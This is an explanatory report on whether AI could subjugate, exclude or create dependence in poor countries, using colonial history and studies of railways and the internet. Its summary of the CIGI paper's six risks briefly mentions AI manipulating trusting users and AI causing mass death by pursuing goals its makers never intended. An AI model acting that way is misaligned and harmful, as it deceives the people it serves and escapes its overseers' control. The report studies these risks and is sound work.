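# Could AI be used to subjugate or displace people in poor countries, and who gains from AI-driven resource extraction?

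## What the question means and who has raised it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions, produce text or images and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks by itself. A handful of companies in a few countries build the strongest systems. Most of the world's people (6.8 billion, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*) live in low- and middle-income countries, few of which build such systems. For some years economists, AI researchers and heads of government have asked whether powerful AI would help these countries catch up or give richer countries power over them.

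People who fear the worse outcome make three different claims, often together. The first, about conquest, is that AI could make it easier for a strong state or company to take over a poor country or drive people off land it wants. The second, about exclusion, is that AI could leave poor countries economically unnecessary because nobody would need their workers or customers. The third, about dependence, is that AI could tie poor countries to foreign suppliers who set the terms.

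Dependence, exclusion and conquest call for different evidence. Anyone can check for dependence today by looking at who owns the chips and models. Full exclusion and the economic case for conquest both require AI that nobody has built yet. Mining is relevant to all three. Companies use AI to find and dig ore, and AI needs metal for its chips and power supply, so a country can matter to the AI economy for its minerals even if hardly anybody there uses AI.

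### Terms

Subjugation means lasting control that a population cannot throw off, whether by outsiders or by rulers whom outsiders keep in power. The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, is a clear example. A government that rents all its software from one foreign company has a weak bargaining position, but this is not subjugation because the government still runs the country.

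Displacement is the removal of people from their land or homes, as when soldiers clear a village to make room for a mine. Economists also use the word for machines replacing workers, but "job loss" is a less confusing name for that. Exclusion is the condition of people whom an economy no longer needs as workers or customers. An employer who pays a seamstress miserably exploits her, but exclusion begins when his foreign customers switch to robot-sewn shirts and nobody will hire her at any wage.

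Developing countries are those the World Bank classifies as low-income or middle-income, such as Mali, India and Brazil. The label is awkward because it also covers China, one of the two leading AI powers. Developing countries have 6.8 billion people, or about 5.4 billion without China. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the smaller figure. "Poor countries" here means the poorest developing countries, chiefly the 25 low-income countries, such as Rwanda.

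Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody has built, is AI that could do nearly all the work humans do, such as drafting a contract, running a laboratory and laying bricks through a robot body.

Two accounting terms help determine who gains from a mine. Resource rent is the sale price of a natural resource minus the full cost of extracting it, including a normal return on capital. If a tonne of copper sells for $10,000 and costs $7,000 to produce, including that return, the rent is $3,000. Value added is the value a stage of production adds to its inputs, and it is paid out as wages, taxes and profits. A refinery that buys ore and power for $60 and sells the metal for $100 adds $40. A country can own the ore but receive little of either if the contract leaves the rent with the mining company and the ore is refined abroad.

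The AI stack consists of the layers an AI service needs: minerals, chips, data centres, cloud services, data, models and applications. When a shopkeeper in Nairobi asks a chatbot for advice, the application may be Kenyan, the model American, the chips Taiwanese and some of the metal Congolese.

### Who makes which claim

*AGI and war*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that strong countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of invading them because most of the value of production goes to people. People are hard to control, and an invader who kills or scatters them destroys what made the country worth having. The United States, for example, gains more from trading with Mexico than it could from occupying it. After AGI, the essay argues, labour would be cheap and natural resources relatively expensive, and an army can seize resources. The essay is a thought experiment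 without data, and it discusses a victor's gains at length but barely covers the expense and losses of the war.

Economists were early to raise the risk of exclusion. Daron Acemoglu (2020) warned that AI designed to replace labour looks even more ominous for developing countries than for rich ones, because most developing countries rely on abundant cheap labour to compete in trade. *AI could keep poor countries poor*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks, "will the world still need what poor countries sell?"

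In The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias considers what would follow if the answer is "no". Almost every country that grew rich after Britain began with textiles, and poor countries lose that first step once robots sew more cheaply than people. They still have raw materials, but if machines do the mining, a company needs only legal permission from the country. Whoever controls the government can sell that permission and keep the proceeds, which makes a coup more tempting than ever. Yglesias concedes that full automation is far from certain, and that cheap AI could also lower the cost of health care and help domestic industry grow. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, describe the same shift as one "from exploitation to irrelevance". They add that it could begin before machines take many jobs, if automated lenders and insurers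 pass over people who leave no digital records. Coefficient Giving's essay contains a milder version, in which poor countries get the benefits of AI years after rich countries do.

Exclusion and subjugation can reinforce each other. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) points out that ruling elites often made concessions to their people because they needed them as workers. Automation weakens that need, and AI surveillance makes protest riskier. The result would be bad government at home, which counts as subjugation in the sense above only where outsiders support the rulers.

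Governments themselves raise the question as one of dependence. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Philip Davis, prime minister of the Bahamas, spoke of "colonisation by data" (the charge that foreign platforms take data as empires took raw materials), according to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). Saint Lucia's prime minister, Philip J. Pierre, warned of a hierarchy in which a few corporations and powerful states control systems that everybody else uses. The speakers, from small and large states alike, did not reject AI, and the vice-president of the Maldives, Hussain Mohamed Latheef, said it could help small islands overcome distance and scale. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who is working with the African Union on an AI strategy, set out the idea more systematically in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026). He said colonialism meant control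 of resources, of knowledge and of the terms of exchange, and that he sees all of these when Africans talk about AI.

Rival powers have adopted this language too. *Digital divide could become new colonialism* (Nnorom, 2026) reports that a Russian official warned in October 2026 that Africa could become a raw-material appendage of the AI economy, and in the same statement offered the continent a research partnership. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates at a Shanghai conference that July warned that advanced computing was concentrating in rich economies. The worry may be sound, but some of those voicing it are competing to supply the technology.

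### Six risks

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examined what developing countries could contribute to controlling catastrophic AI risks. In December 2024, Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and a new group of colleagues published an early full statement of what those countries themselves stand to lose, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), through the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above the human level, which is close to AGI. They expected the leading models to reach that point in five to ten years, so between 2029 and 2034. By the Global South they mean more than 130 countries, excluding China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore.

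Their argument is that AI would hit these countries harder because of weaknesses they already have. They name weak state institutions, reliance on labour-intensive manufacturing for export, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and cultures that already hold a subordinate place in the world. From there they reach six risks:

1. People could face a much harsher economy. Companies in rich countries could automate the telephone, computing and factory work that they now send abroad, and cheap labour would stop being an advantage.
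2. Armed conflict could do far more damage. Autonomous weapons spare the attacker's soldiers and so lower the political price of war, and small groups could launch large attacks. Outside powers already supply arms to factions in Sudan, and could pass on AI weapons in the same way.
3. Dictatorships could become harsher and last longer. AI agents could watch dissidents without pause, and automated enforcers would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order or turn on the ruler. Many of the countries lack data-protection laws or independent courts that could stand in the way.
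4. AI could manipulate people on a new scale, since a system that knows its user well and sounds like a friend wins trust easily.
5. Western culture could push others further aside. Models learn mostly from Western text, and the people who then rate their answers bring their own values. Abungu and colleagues doubt that extra training on local data would change much.
6. AI could cause mass death by accident, up to human extinction, if it pursued goals that its makers never intended.

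The support for these is uneven. The passages on war and dictatorship build on things that armies and police forces already do. The passage on manipulation has much weaker support. It relies partly on a survey that found high trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, although the paper's own definition of the Global South excludes China. It also relies on a study linking education to disbelief in scientific misinformation, from which Abungu and colleagues infer that less-educated people would also be easier for AI to manipulate. Accidental extinction threatens rich countries as much as poor ones.

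The six risks do not include conquest by a foreign army or the loss of land to mines. The economic risk is about exclusion, the cultural one is close to dependence, and war and dictatorship amount to subjugation only if outsiders keep the winners in power.

Abungu and colleagues have little faith in national regulation, because users can get round a ban with software that hides their location and regulators are short of money and expertise. They want governments to act while others are still developing the technology, by appointing study groups specifically on highly capable AI and forming coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states.

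### The World Bank's "lifeline"

In August 2026 the World Bank gave nearly the opposite advice. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in the foreword to the bank's flagship *World Development Report* that AI has thrown developing economies a "lifeline" and that they should leave worrying about doom to rich countries.

The argument that AI could be a lifeline starts from a shortage of expertise. Poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and training more takes generations, but AI can supply some of their expertise by text message or voice call. In Ghana, a tutoring service called Rori, which works on basic phones, gave pupils nearly a year's worth of mathematics for as little as $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560. AI is also spreading faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took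 about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and computers about 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

Gill treats delay as the larger danger. Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. The bank recommends that poor countries adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later, if at all, build frontier models. Adapting the tools matters most. In Nigeria, for example, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

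The evidence comes mostly from pilot projects, and the World Bank team acknowledges that definitive proof of faster growth, better jobs or better services at scale is hard to find. Of the articles on AI in health care that the team counted, only 0.2 percent measured any effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

Taken literally, Gill's advice about doom sets aside only extinction, one of the six risks. Several of the others appear in the foreword's own list of dangers, which includes lost call-centre jobs, stealthier misinformation, political repression and deeper dependence on foreign technology. The main disagreement is over what kind of technology AI is. Gill's colleagues class it with steam power and electricity, which benefited the countries that used them well, whoever had invented them. Abungu and colleagues had already objected that electricity never took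 on new tasks by itself. The bank's advice is good if AI remains a tool that makes nurses and farmers more capable. But if AI replaces them and garment workers too, adopting it early does not restore the value of what a poor country sells. The bank studied tools in use in 2026 and the CIGI paper concerns systems expected years later, so the bank could be right at first and the CIGI paper right later. In that case, by following the advice to leave the longer-term worry to others, developing countries would miss the period in which Abungu and colleagues think they could still influence the outcome.

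### AI in late 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal, using other software and the web. Abungu and colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with an agent that ordered a pizza by telephone. Two years later, agents carry out complex tasks on their own, and people with little programming experience build working applications by describing them in ordinary language. AI lags well behind in physical work, which matters for mines, farms and factories. On the World Bank's list of 17 leading listed companies at the end of 2025, eleven are American, two are Chinese, and the rest are chip firms from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Use has spread much more widely than ownership. One in five small firms that the bank surveyed in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand uses AI chatbots, only modestly below the American share,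 though mainly to look things up, write and translate. The survey included only registered firms with at least five workers, so it did not cover street traders or family farms. The gap is much wider among all internet users. In April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries and 4.7 percent of those in lower-middle-income ones had done so.

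## How earlier technologies made conquest and colonial extraction cheaper

Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent by 1914, according to an estimate that the American historian Daniel Headrick quotes in the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (2010). Most earlier historians had explained this expansion by what Europeans wanted, such as converts, raw materials, markets or glory. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Headrick objected that Europeans also needed the means to conquer. He argued that new machines and medicines opened places where earlier Europeans had tried and failed. On this view, inventions can make conquest cheaper, and people now fear that AI will do the same.

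### What each tool did

An invading army had to reach the interior, survive there, win its battles and then answer to a government thousands of kilometres away. Before the nineteenth century, Europeans in tropical Africa rarely managed to reach the interior and survive there.

Steamboats made it easier for European powers to attack inland. Their sailing ships dominated the oceans from the 1500s but were too hard to maneuver on rivers, so even the Portuguese often held only coastal possessions in Africa, according to Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies*. Steamboats could carry soldiers and supplies upstream and bring cannons within range of riverside towns. In the First Opium War (1839–42), the British iron steamer *Nemesis* fought its way up Chinese rivers too shallow for large warships.

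Steamboats were of little use in Africa until quinine protected their crews from malaria. About a third of the Europeans on a British steamer expedition up the Niger in 1841 died. Doctors already treated fevers with quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree. Macmillan's *Tools for Empire Building* describes how Europeans began taking it around 1850 to prevent malaria. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* spent months on the Niger and its tributary the Benue. Its crew took quinine every day, and no European on board died of fever.

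Until the 1830s, British infantry carried a musket much like the one used at the Battle of Blenheim in 1704, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article Headrick published in 1979. Many Africans and Asians owned muskets too. Breech-loading rifles, which are loaded at the rear of the barrel, let soldiers fire several times faster than with muskets, and do so lying down. The Maxim gun of 1884 used the recoil of each shot to load the next and fired about ten bullets a second. A few hundred men with such weapons could defeat thousands who had muskets or spears. To keep this advantage, the colonial powers agreed in Brussels in 1890 to restrict imports of modern rifles into most of tropical Africa.

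The telegraph made colonies cheaper to hold. In the 1830s a letter from London took five months or more to reach India by sea, so a governor there had to meet any emergency with the troops he had. By the 1870s a telegram took hours, so Britain could keep smaller garrisons in each colony and move soldiers to wherever a revolt broke out.

Headrick calls technology a necessary but perhaps not sufficient explanation for these conquests in Africa and Asia, and his later book is largely about places where it explains little. Britain had conquered much of India before any of these inventions mattered, which he attributes more to tactics and organisation than to weapons. The British lost a war in Afghanistan in 1842. The French conquest of Algeria, which began in 1830, eventually tied down about 100,000 soldiers.

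### Omdurman and Adwa

The most lopsided battle of the period was on 2 September 1898 at Omdurman, near Khartoum. A British and Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought the forces of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. About 50,000 Mahdists attacked across open ground. At least 10,000 of them died, most within a few hours, and Kitchener lost about 48 men.

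The casualty ratio at Omdurman shows what happened when men on foot charged artillery, quick-firing rifles and Maxim guns in daylight, but it is a poor measure of what conquering Sudan cost. Kitchener had spent more than two years getting there, with gunboats on the Nile and a railway that his engineers laid across the desert for the campaign. Around two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. The Mahdists had rifles too, many captured in the 1880s, but they were short of good ammunition and could not easily buy more. Their commander also chose his tactics badly. In 1883 the Mahdists had drawn an Egyptian army equipped with modern rifles and artillery deep into dry country and destroyed it.

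Ethiopia is the main counterexample. For years its emperor, Menelik II, had bought rifles and ammunition from French, Russian and even Italian suppliers. When Italy invaded from its colony of Eritrea, he assembled about 100,000 people, most of them with firearms, and some artillery. They defeated an Italian force of fewer than 20,000 near the town of Adwa on 1 March 1896, killing about 6,000 and taking some 3,000 prisoner. Thousands of Ethiopians died too. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

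Rifles were only part of the reason Ethiopia won. The Italian brigades lost touch with one another on a night march, partly because of a bad map, and the Ethiopians had far more men. But an invader with better technology could usually recover from a mistake. In 1879 Zulu soldiers, most of them armed with spears, wiped out a British column at Isandlwana, killing about 1,300 men. Britain sent reinforcements and defeated the Zulu kingdom, which had no supply of modern weapons, within six months. Menelik did have such a supply, and Italy stayed out of Ethiopia for almost forty years. It invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia could not match, and occupied the country until 1941.

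### Local allies

Small bands of Spaniards had overthrown large empires three centuries before the Maxim gun. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered Peru with fewer than 200. Steel swords, armour and horses gave them an advantage in battle, though many Spaniards in Mexico gave up metal armour for the quilted cotton that the Aztecs wore. The defenders still nearly wiped them out more than once. Diseases that the Spaniards brought killed far more people than their weapons did.

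European conquerors also relied on local allies. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, well over nine-tenths of his army were local people, above all soldiers from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and kidnapped the winner. When an Inca army besieged his men in Cuzco in 1536, their Andean allies grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000, and two of the Inca commander's brothers changed sides to join them. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the Indian port of Goa in 1510 with the help of a local sea captain, and used local men to garrison the ports he captured.

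The Spaniards offered one group a way to beat an old enemy, and each victory brought more groups into the alliance. Afterwards, they ruled through existing nobles and collected tribute through existing channels. Tlaxcala, one of their allies, kept privileges for generations. The Spaniards had less control where their alliances were weak. In Yucatán, they made unreliable bargains with local dynasties and never controlled the whole peninsula.

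A technical lead therefore went furthest where the defenders could not buy the same weapons and the invader could find local partners. Britain had both advantages in Sudan. Italy had some Eritrean troops at Adwa, but the Ethiopian lords it had hoped to win over fought for Menelik, who had rifles too. The first condition was also missing on the grasslands of North and South America, where Native peoples acquired horses and, as Headrick relates, Europeans long failed to conquer them. This rule comes from a few famous wars, so it is only a guide to what to look for, but later wars are consistent with it. After 1945 France, the Soviet Union and the United States controlled the air over countries whose insurgents had weak air defences, and they still lost on the ground. Headrick concludes that power over nature does not necessarily bring power over people. Those insurgents could get effective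 rifles and explosives, often from a rival great power.

### Rubber in the Congo

After paying for conquest, colonial rulers had to make the territory profitable. King Leopold had few officials and little money to do this in the Congo Free State. After the invention of the air-filled tyre raised demand for rubber, he handed two large forest areas to private companies, Abir and Anversoise, in 1892. He was a majority shareholder in both.

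*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero 2021) describes how few Europeans two companies needed to extract rubber in the Congo. Each collecting post had one or two European agents, who commanded 25 to 80 guards with rifles. Another 65 to 100 guards with old muzzle-loading guns lived in the surrounding villages. The companies recruited the guards from other parts of the Congo so that they would not hesitate to hurt the villagers. Every man in the villages had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber a fortnight, which in one district took ten days out of fourteen in the forest. Guards whipped, imprisoned or killed those who fell short, and had to produce a human hand for each bullet they used. Chiefs who refused to cooperate were removed or killed. In July 1902 the guards around a single post imprisoned 44 chiefs. Historians estimate that 10 million people, about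 half the population of the whole Congo, died between 1880 and 1920, though nobody had taken a census beforehand. By 1905 the rubber vines were nearly exhausted, and both companies left in 1906.

To measure the companies' lasting effects, Lowes and Montero compared villages just inside the concessions with villages just outside. In 1892 nobody in Europe had a proper map of the interior, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins, plus a margin of 25 kilometres in Abir's case. The resulting borders cut across ethnic territories and match no modern political boundary, so villages on either side should have been similar until the companies arrived. Lowes and Montero checked this for rainfall, soil, altitude, malaria, distance to the coast and, where records exist, earlier population and exposure to the slave trade, and found no abrupt change at the border.

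They then used household surveys from 2007 and 2014 to estimate an equation of this form:

outcome = constant + γ × (1 if inside the concession, 0 if outside) + trend in distance to the border + personal characteristics + error

The trend, fitted separately on each side of the border, accounts for gradual change across the landscape, and γ is the sudden jump at the border. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. People just inside the border had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, where the average was about five. They were also about 26 percent less wealthy, by an index of household possessions, and women and children were shorter for their age. The size of the effect is uncertain because the surveys covered only 85 clusters of households within 100 kilometres of the border. For schooling, the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.6 years.

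To find out why fourteen years of rubber collection still mattered a century later, Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the old concession border whose residents' families come from both sides. Village chiefs inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. The companies had turned chiefs into enforcers, and some of the families they favoured seem to have kept the job. People from inside the concessions were also more trusting and readier to share income, the opposite of what Lowes and Montero had expected. They suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because they could not rely on their chiefs, and that this let bad chiefs stay. The link from chiefs to poverty rests on correlations and is the most speculative part of the study. Among families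 who had moved to Gemena, the gap in schooling and income between those from inside and outside the concessions disappeared by the second generation, which suggests that the cause is something about the villages themselves.

The estimate has two other weaknesses. Some people probably fled the concessions while the companies were there, and no records show how many or who. Lowes and Montero calculate that selective flight could explain the whole gap only if it was very common. Villages outside the concessions also suffered forced labour under Leopold and later Belgium, so the estimate measures only the additional damage from worse treatment inside them, and the full damage was probably larger.

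### Sugar in Java

The Dutch also ran Java, in what is now Indonesia, for profit. Under the Cultivation System, from the early 1830s to the 1870s, they forced villagers to grow export crops. At its height the system supplied over a third of the Dutch government's revenue. *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2018) studies the sugar part of the system. The Dutch set up 94 water-powered sugar factories, and villages within about four to seven kilometres of each had to grow cane on part of their land, officially up to a fifth. By the 1860s more than 2.5 million people worked in the factories or hauled cane and firewood to them.

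Dell and Olken first studied how a factory affected its surroundings. A factory needed a river, flat land and enough distance from the next factory, and many places along the same rivers would have served equally well. So they used a computer to generate 1,000 alternative maps, each with the factories moved 5 to 20 kilometres along the river to other suitable sites, and measured how living conditions changed with distance from these imaginary factories. If the real sites show a pattern that almost none of the alternative maps show, geography and chance are poor explanations for it.

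The real factory sites stood out. The comparison excludes factories with a modern sugar plant nearby, so that the results don't simply reflect continuing sugar production. Men within a few kilometres of the remaining sites were about 18 percentage points less likely to work in farming than men 10 to 20 kilometres away, and more likely to work in manufacturing or shops. Households near the sites consumed about 10 percent more, and people had about one more year of schooling. These areas had denser roads and railways in 1900 and still do. The food industries that grew up around cheap local sugar remained after the original factories had gone.

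Dell and Olken also studied what forced cane-growing did to the villages themselves. A Dutch commission in the 1850s had listed the roughly 10,000 villages in the system, and they matched over 6,000 of them to modern locations. They then compared places on either side of the system's border, much as Lowes and Montero did, while allowing for distance to the factory. People in the forced villages had about 0.22 years more schooling than people just outside and were somewhat less likely to farm, but their consumption was not measurably higher. The villages also owned more communal land, because the Dutch had given village heads power over land and the heads had made much of it communal. Dell and Olken think that income from this land later helped pay for schools.

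Dell and Olken still think it likely that the system did great harm to the people who lived under it. In MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia*, Olken says the paper does not argue that Dutch rule was a net good for them. Because the study compares places within a Dutch colony, it cannot show how Java would have developed without the Dutch, a question Dell and Olken consider unanswerable. It also cannot rule out that some of the factory towns' advantage came at the expense of the rest of the island. But if the towns had gained at their neighbours' expense, places slightly further away would have done worse than more distant ones, and they did not.

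### Why the two places differ

The colonial regimes in Java and the Congo both used forced labour and ruled through village heads, whom they rewarded or replaced as it suited them. In Java, the Dutch made the office hereditary after 1854. Ruling through village heads therefore cannot fully explain why the Congo villages did worse.

Dell and Olken point to two differences between sugar and rubber. Cane is heavy and must be milled soon after harvest, so the Dutch had to build factories near the fields, along with roads and railways to carry the sugar to port. Rubber only needed to be cut into cubes and dried, and it could be shipped out by river. When the companies left the Congo, there was nothing for anyone to take over. Time probably mattered too. Cane grows back, but the wild rubber vines were running out and plantations elsewhere were about to bring the price down, so Abir and Anversoise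 had reason to strip the forest quickly.

The contrast between Java and the Congo is smaller than the headline results suggest, because Java's large gains were near the factories. The closest equivalent to the Congo comparison is the border between forced and unforced villages in Java, where the gain was about a fifth of a year of schooling, compared with a loss of 1.4 years in the Congo. Beyond land and schools, coercion alone did little for Java's villages, and most of the later prosperity was around the factories and roads.

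In colonial Peru, Spain forced villagers to leave home and dig silver at Potosí. Dell found that the districts that supplied the miners were still poorer centuries later. The silver went abroad, and the roads ran through other districts, where Spanish landowners lived.

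## Who gained from steam power, telephones and the internet

Steam engines pushed gunboats up African rivers, but far more of them drove spinning machines and pulled trains. Civilian machines can also widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Incomes grow faster where farms and factories adopt a new machine early and widely than where they adopt it late or little. Over a century, even a small difference in growth rates produces a large gap in income.

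### Britain and India

Indermit Gill uses India as his main example of the harm from delay. According to the figures in his foreword to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report*, Britain's income per person grew from roughly four to ten times India's over the more than two hundred years between the start of the Industrial Revolution and the end of the twentieth century. India would have kept pace if its income per person had grown only about 0.4 percentage points a year faster.

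Ratios like these depend on how economists convert currencies. *Railroads of the Raj* (Donaldson 2018) cites an estimate that American income per person in 1869 was four times India's after adjusting for lower Indian prices, and ten times at market exchange rates. Either of Gill's figures could therefore describe the same gap, and he does not say how he converted them. Historians agree that the gap grew, but they argue about why.

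In the nineteenth century, Indian nationalists blamed British policy for India falling behind Britain. Around 1700, Parliament had banned imports of printed Indian cottons to protect English cloth makers. Once Britain ruled India, machine-made cloth from Lancashire entered the country at low duties or none. When the colonial government taxed imported cloth in the 1890s to raise money, London made it put a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills. An independent government could have protected its first factories from imports, as the United States did. But China, which no European power ever ruled as a whole, also fell far behind Britain, so colonial policy cannot fully explain the gap.

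The economic historian Robert Allen argues that prices explain why Britain mechanised before India. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour and burned coal paid for itself in Lancashire. In India, where spinners earned far less, early spinning machines would have lost money. This explains the first decades well, but it works less well for the period after about 1850, when better machines had become profitable in Bombay too and Indian merchants opened mills there. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that in 1910 one New England mill worker did as much work as nearly six in India, on much the same machines.

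Other economists stress institutions, meaning the rules and habits that govern property, work, taxes and schooling. Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compared Indian districts where British officials had let landlords collect the land tax with districts where farmers paid it themselves. Long after independence, the landlord districts still invested less in farming and had lower yields. But British officials had set up the landlord system, so this explanation partly overlaps with the colonial one.

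Policy, prices and institutions probably all contributed, but no experiment can separate their effects. Britain also governed India for much of the period, so the two countries are a poor guide to the effects of technology between independent states.

### Late adoption and light use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) followed 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet, through 132 countries over two centuries. They measured the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, and the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology a country uses, relative to rich countries, once the technology has spread. A country with a single railway line has adopted the railway, but it uses the railway less intensively than a country with a line to every market town.

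Over the two centuries, the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new inventions shrank, but the gap in how intensively they used them grew. Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags explain a significant part of the growth in the income gap in the nineteenth century, and that differences in intensity of use explain its growth in the twentieth. In the 2013 working-paper version, they calculated that these changes together account for 80 percent of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820.

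The income gap between rich and poor countries can widen even as new technologies reach poor countries sooner. In a made-up example, two countries each produce 100 units per worker, and a new technology doubles output where people use it fully. The rich country adopts it at once. The poor country gets it 80 years later and uses it 80 percent as intensively, so its output rises by 80 percent instead of 100. A second technology, also capable of doubling output, reaches the poor country after 20 years, but people there use it 40 percent as intensively.

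| Stage | Rich country | Poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either technology | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| First technology, rich country only (80 years) | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| First technology in both | 200 | 180 | 1.1 |
| Second technology, rich country only (20 years) | 400 | 180 | 2.2 |
| Second technology in both | 400 | 252 | 1.6 |

The second technology arrived four times faster than the first and still left the poor country further behind. A delay lowers a country's income until the technology arrives, but light use keeps income lower afterwards, and the losses from successive technologies multiply. If the poor country had used the second technology as intensively as the first, the final ratio would have been 1.2. In reality, new technologies keep coming, so a country that always adopts them late stays behind, and shorter lags do help. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the growing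 gap in intensity of use outweighed the benefit of shorter lags.

The calculation rests on a model of economic growth, and it doesn't explain why poor countries use new technology less. Bad schools or unreliable power could keep a country poor and also limit how many computers it has. To measure a technology's own effect on people, economists need to study places that got it for reasons unrelated to how well they were already doing.

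### Railways in India

India's first railway line opened in 1853, only 23 years after the line between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1930 the network was 67,000 kilometres long. Little else about the economy changed as quickly. In 1900 factories produced 1.6 percent of India's output, and in 1930 farmers irrigated only 19 percent of the land they cultivated.

Before the railway, bullocks carried most inland goods, at no more than 30 kilometres a day, and the roads were almost useless in the monsoon. Trains covered 600 kilometres a day. Donaldson, an economist, used colonial records of 17 crops and their local prices to calculate real farm income per acre in 192 districts for the years 1870 to 1930. He then estimated this equation:

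log of real farm income per acre = district constant + year constant + γ × (1 if a railway has reached the district, 0 if not) + error

The district constant accounts for anything permanent about a district, such as good soil, and the year constant accounts for anything that affected all of India at once. So γ measures how a district's income changed when the railway came, compared with districts whose railway access did not change. Donaldson estimates γ at 0.164, a gain of about 16 percent. That is large, given that real farm income per acre rose by about 35 percent in sixty years.

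The estimate would be too high if officials had built railways in districts that they expected to prosper anyway. Donaldson checked this with more than 40,000 kilometres of lines that officials planned and never built. Some were part of a thirty-year plan by the viceroy John Lawrence, which his successor cancelled as too expensive. Incomes did not rise along the unbuilt lines, as they should have if planners had been good at picking such districts. Military aims also usually outweighed economic ones when the government chose routes. About half of the gain came from cheaper trade, which let districts sell what they grew best and buy the rest from elsewhere.

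It is much harder to tell which Indians received the money. The figures are for income per acre, not per person, and the records do not show how landlords, tenants, moneylenders and the state divided it. In an article for the London School of Economics, Donaldson (2014) acknowledged that the study does not cover how much incomes varied from year to year, although famine was a constant concern. British investors did well whatever the harvest, because the colonial government guaranteed the early railway companies a return and made up any shortfall from Indian taxes.

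### Internet and mobile money in Africa

Until 2009, much of Africa relied on satellite links and a few old undersea cables for its internet. Ten new cables reached the coast between 2009 and 2012, in an order that depended partly on engineering delays. In a 2019 paper, the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen used this timing to compare people living within about 560 metres of a fibre-optic line with people up to 11 kilometres away, before and after their country's cable landed. The comparison measures the effect of fast internet if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They found that the share of people with a job rose by 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points more near the lines, depending on the survey. The new jobs were mostly in skilled occupations, yet people with little schooling gained about as much as people with more.

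Roodman (2024) repeated the analysis in a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, and most of the gain disappeared. In 2012 Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones. Phone masts serve people much further than 560 metres from a fibre line, so many of the people Hjort and Poulsen treated as unconnected probably had service. Many of the surveys also identified places only by the name of a town or district, which can be several kilometres wide. In one set of surveys, mobile internet coverage in 2014 was worse in the "connected" zone than in the comparison zone.

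Roodman first corrected the locations and some of the data, which lowered the average gain in employment from 3.6 percentage points to 2.6. When he also drew wider zones, which match the coverage maps far better, the gain fell to about 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.4 points either way. Hjort and Poulsen had also found brighter lights at night near the lines, but most of that effect came from a change of satellites between 2009 and 2010. Roodman's estimate deserves more weight because his zones are more realistic, but it is still consistent with a gain of nearly two points.

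Hjort and Tian (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries*, reviewed 153 studies and concluded that the gains from the internet are sizeable in many settings, though not all. One of the stronger studies covers 14 low- and middle-income countries and uses the fact that 3G, an early form of mobile internet, spread more slowly where lightning is frequent. It found that a 10-percentage-point rise in 3G coverage raised employment by 2.1 percentage points. In Brazil, broadband raised wages by about 2 percent on average and by more for senior staff. People without a connection did not benefit directly, and they are still the majority in the poorest regions. About 30 percent of sub-Saharan Africans use the internet, compared with 73 percent of Latin Americans.

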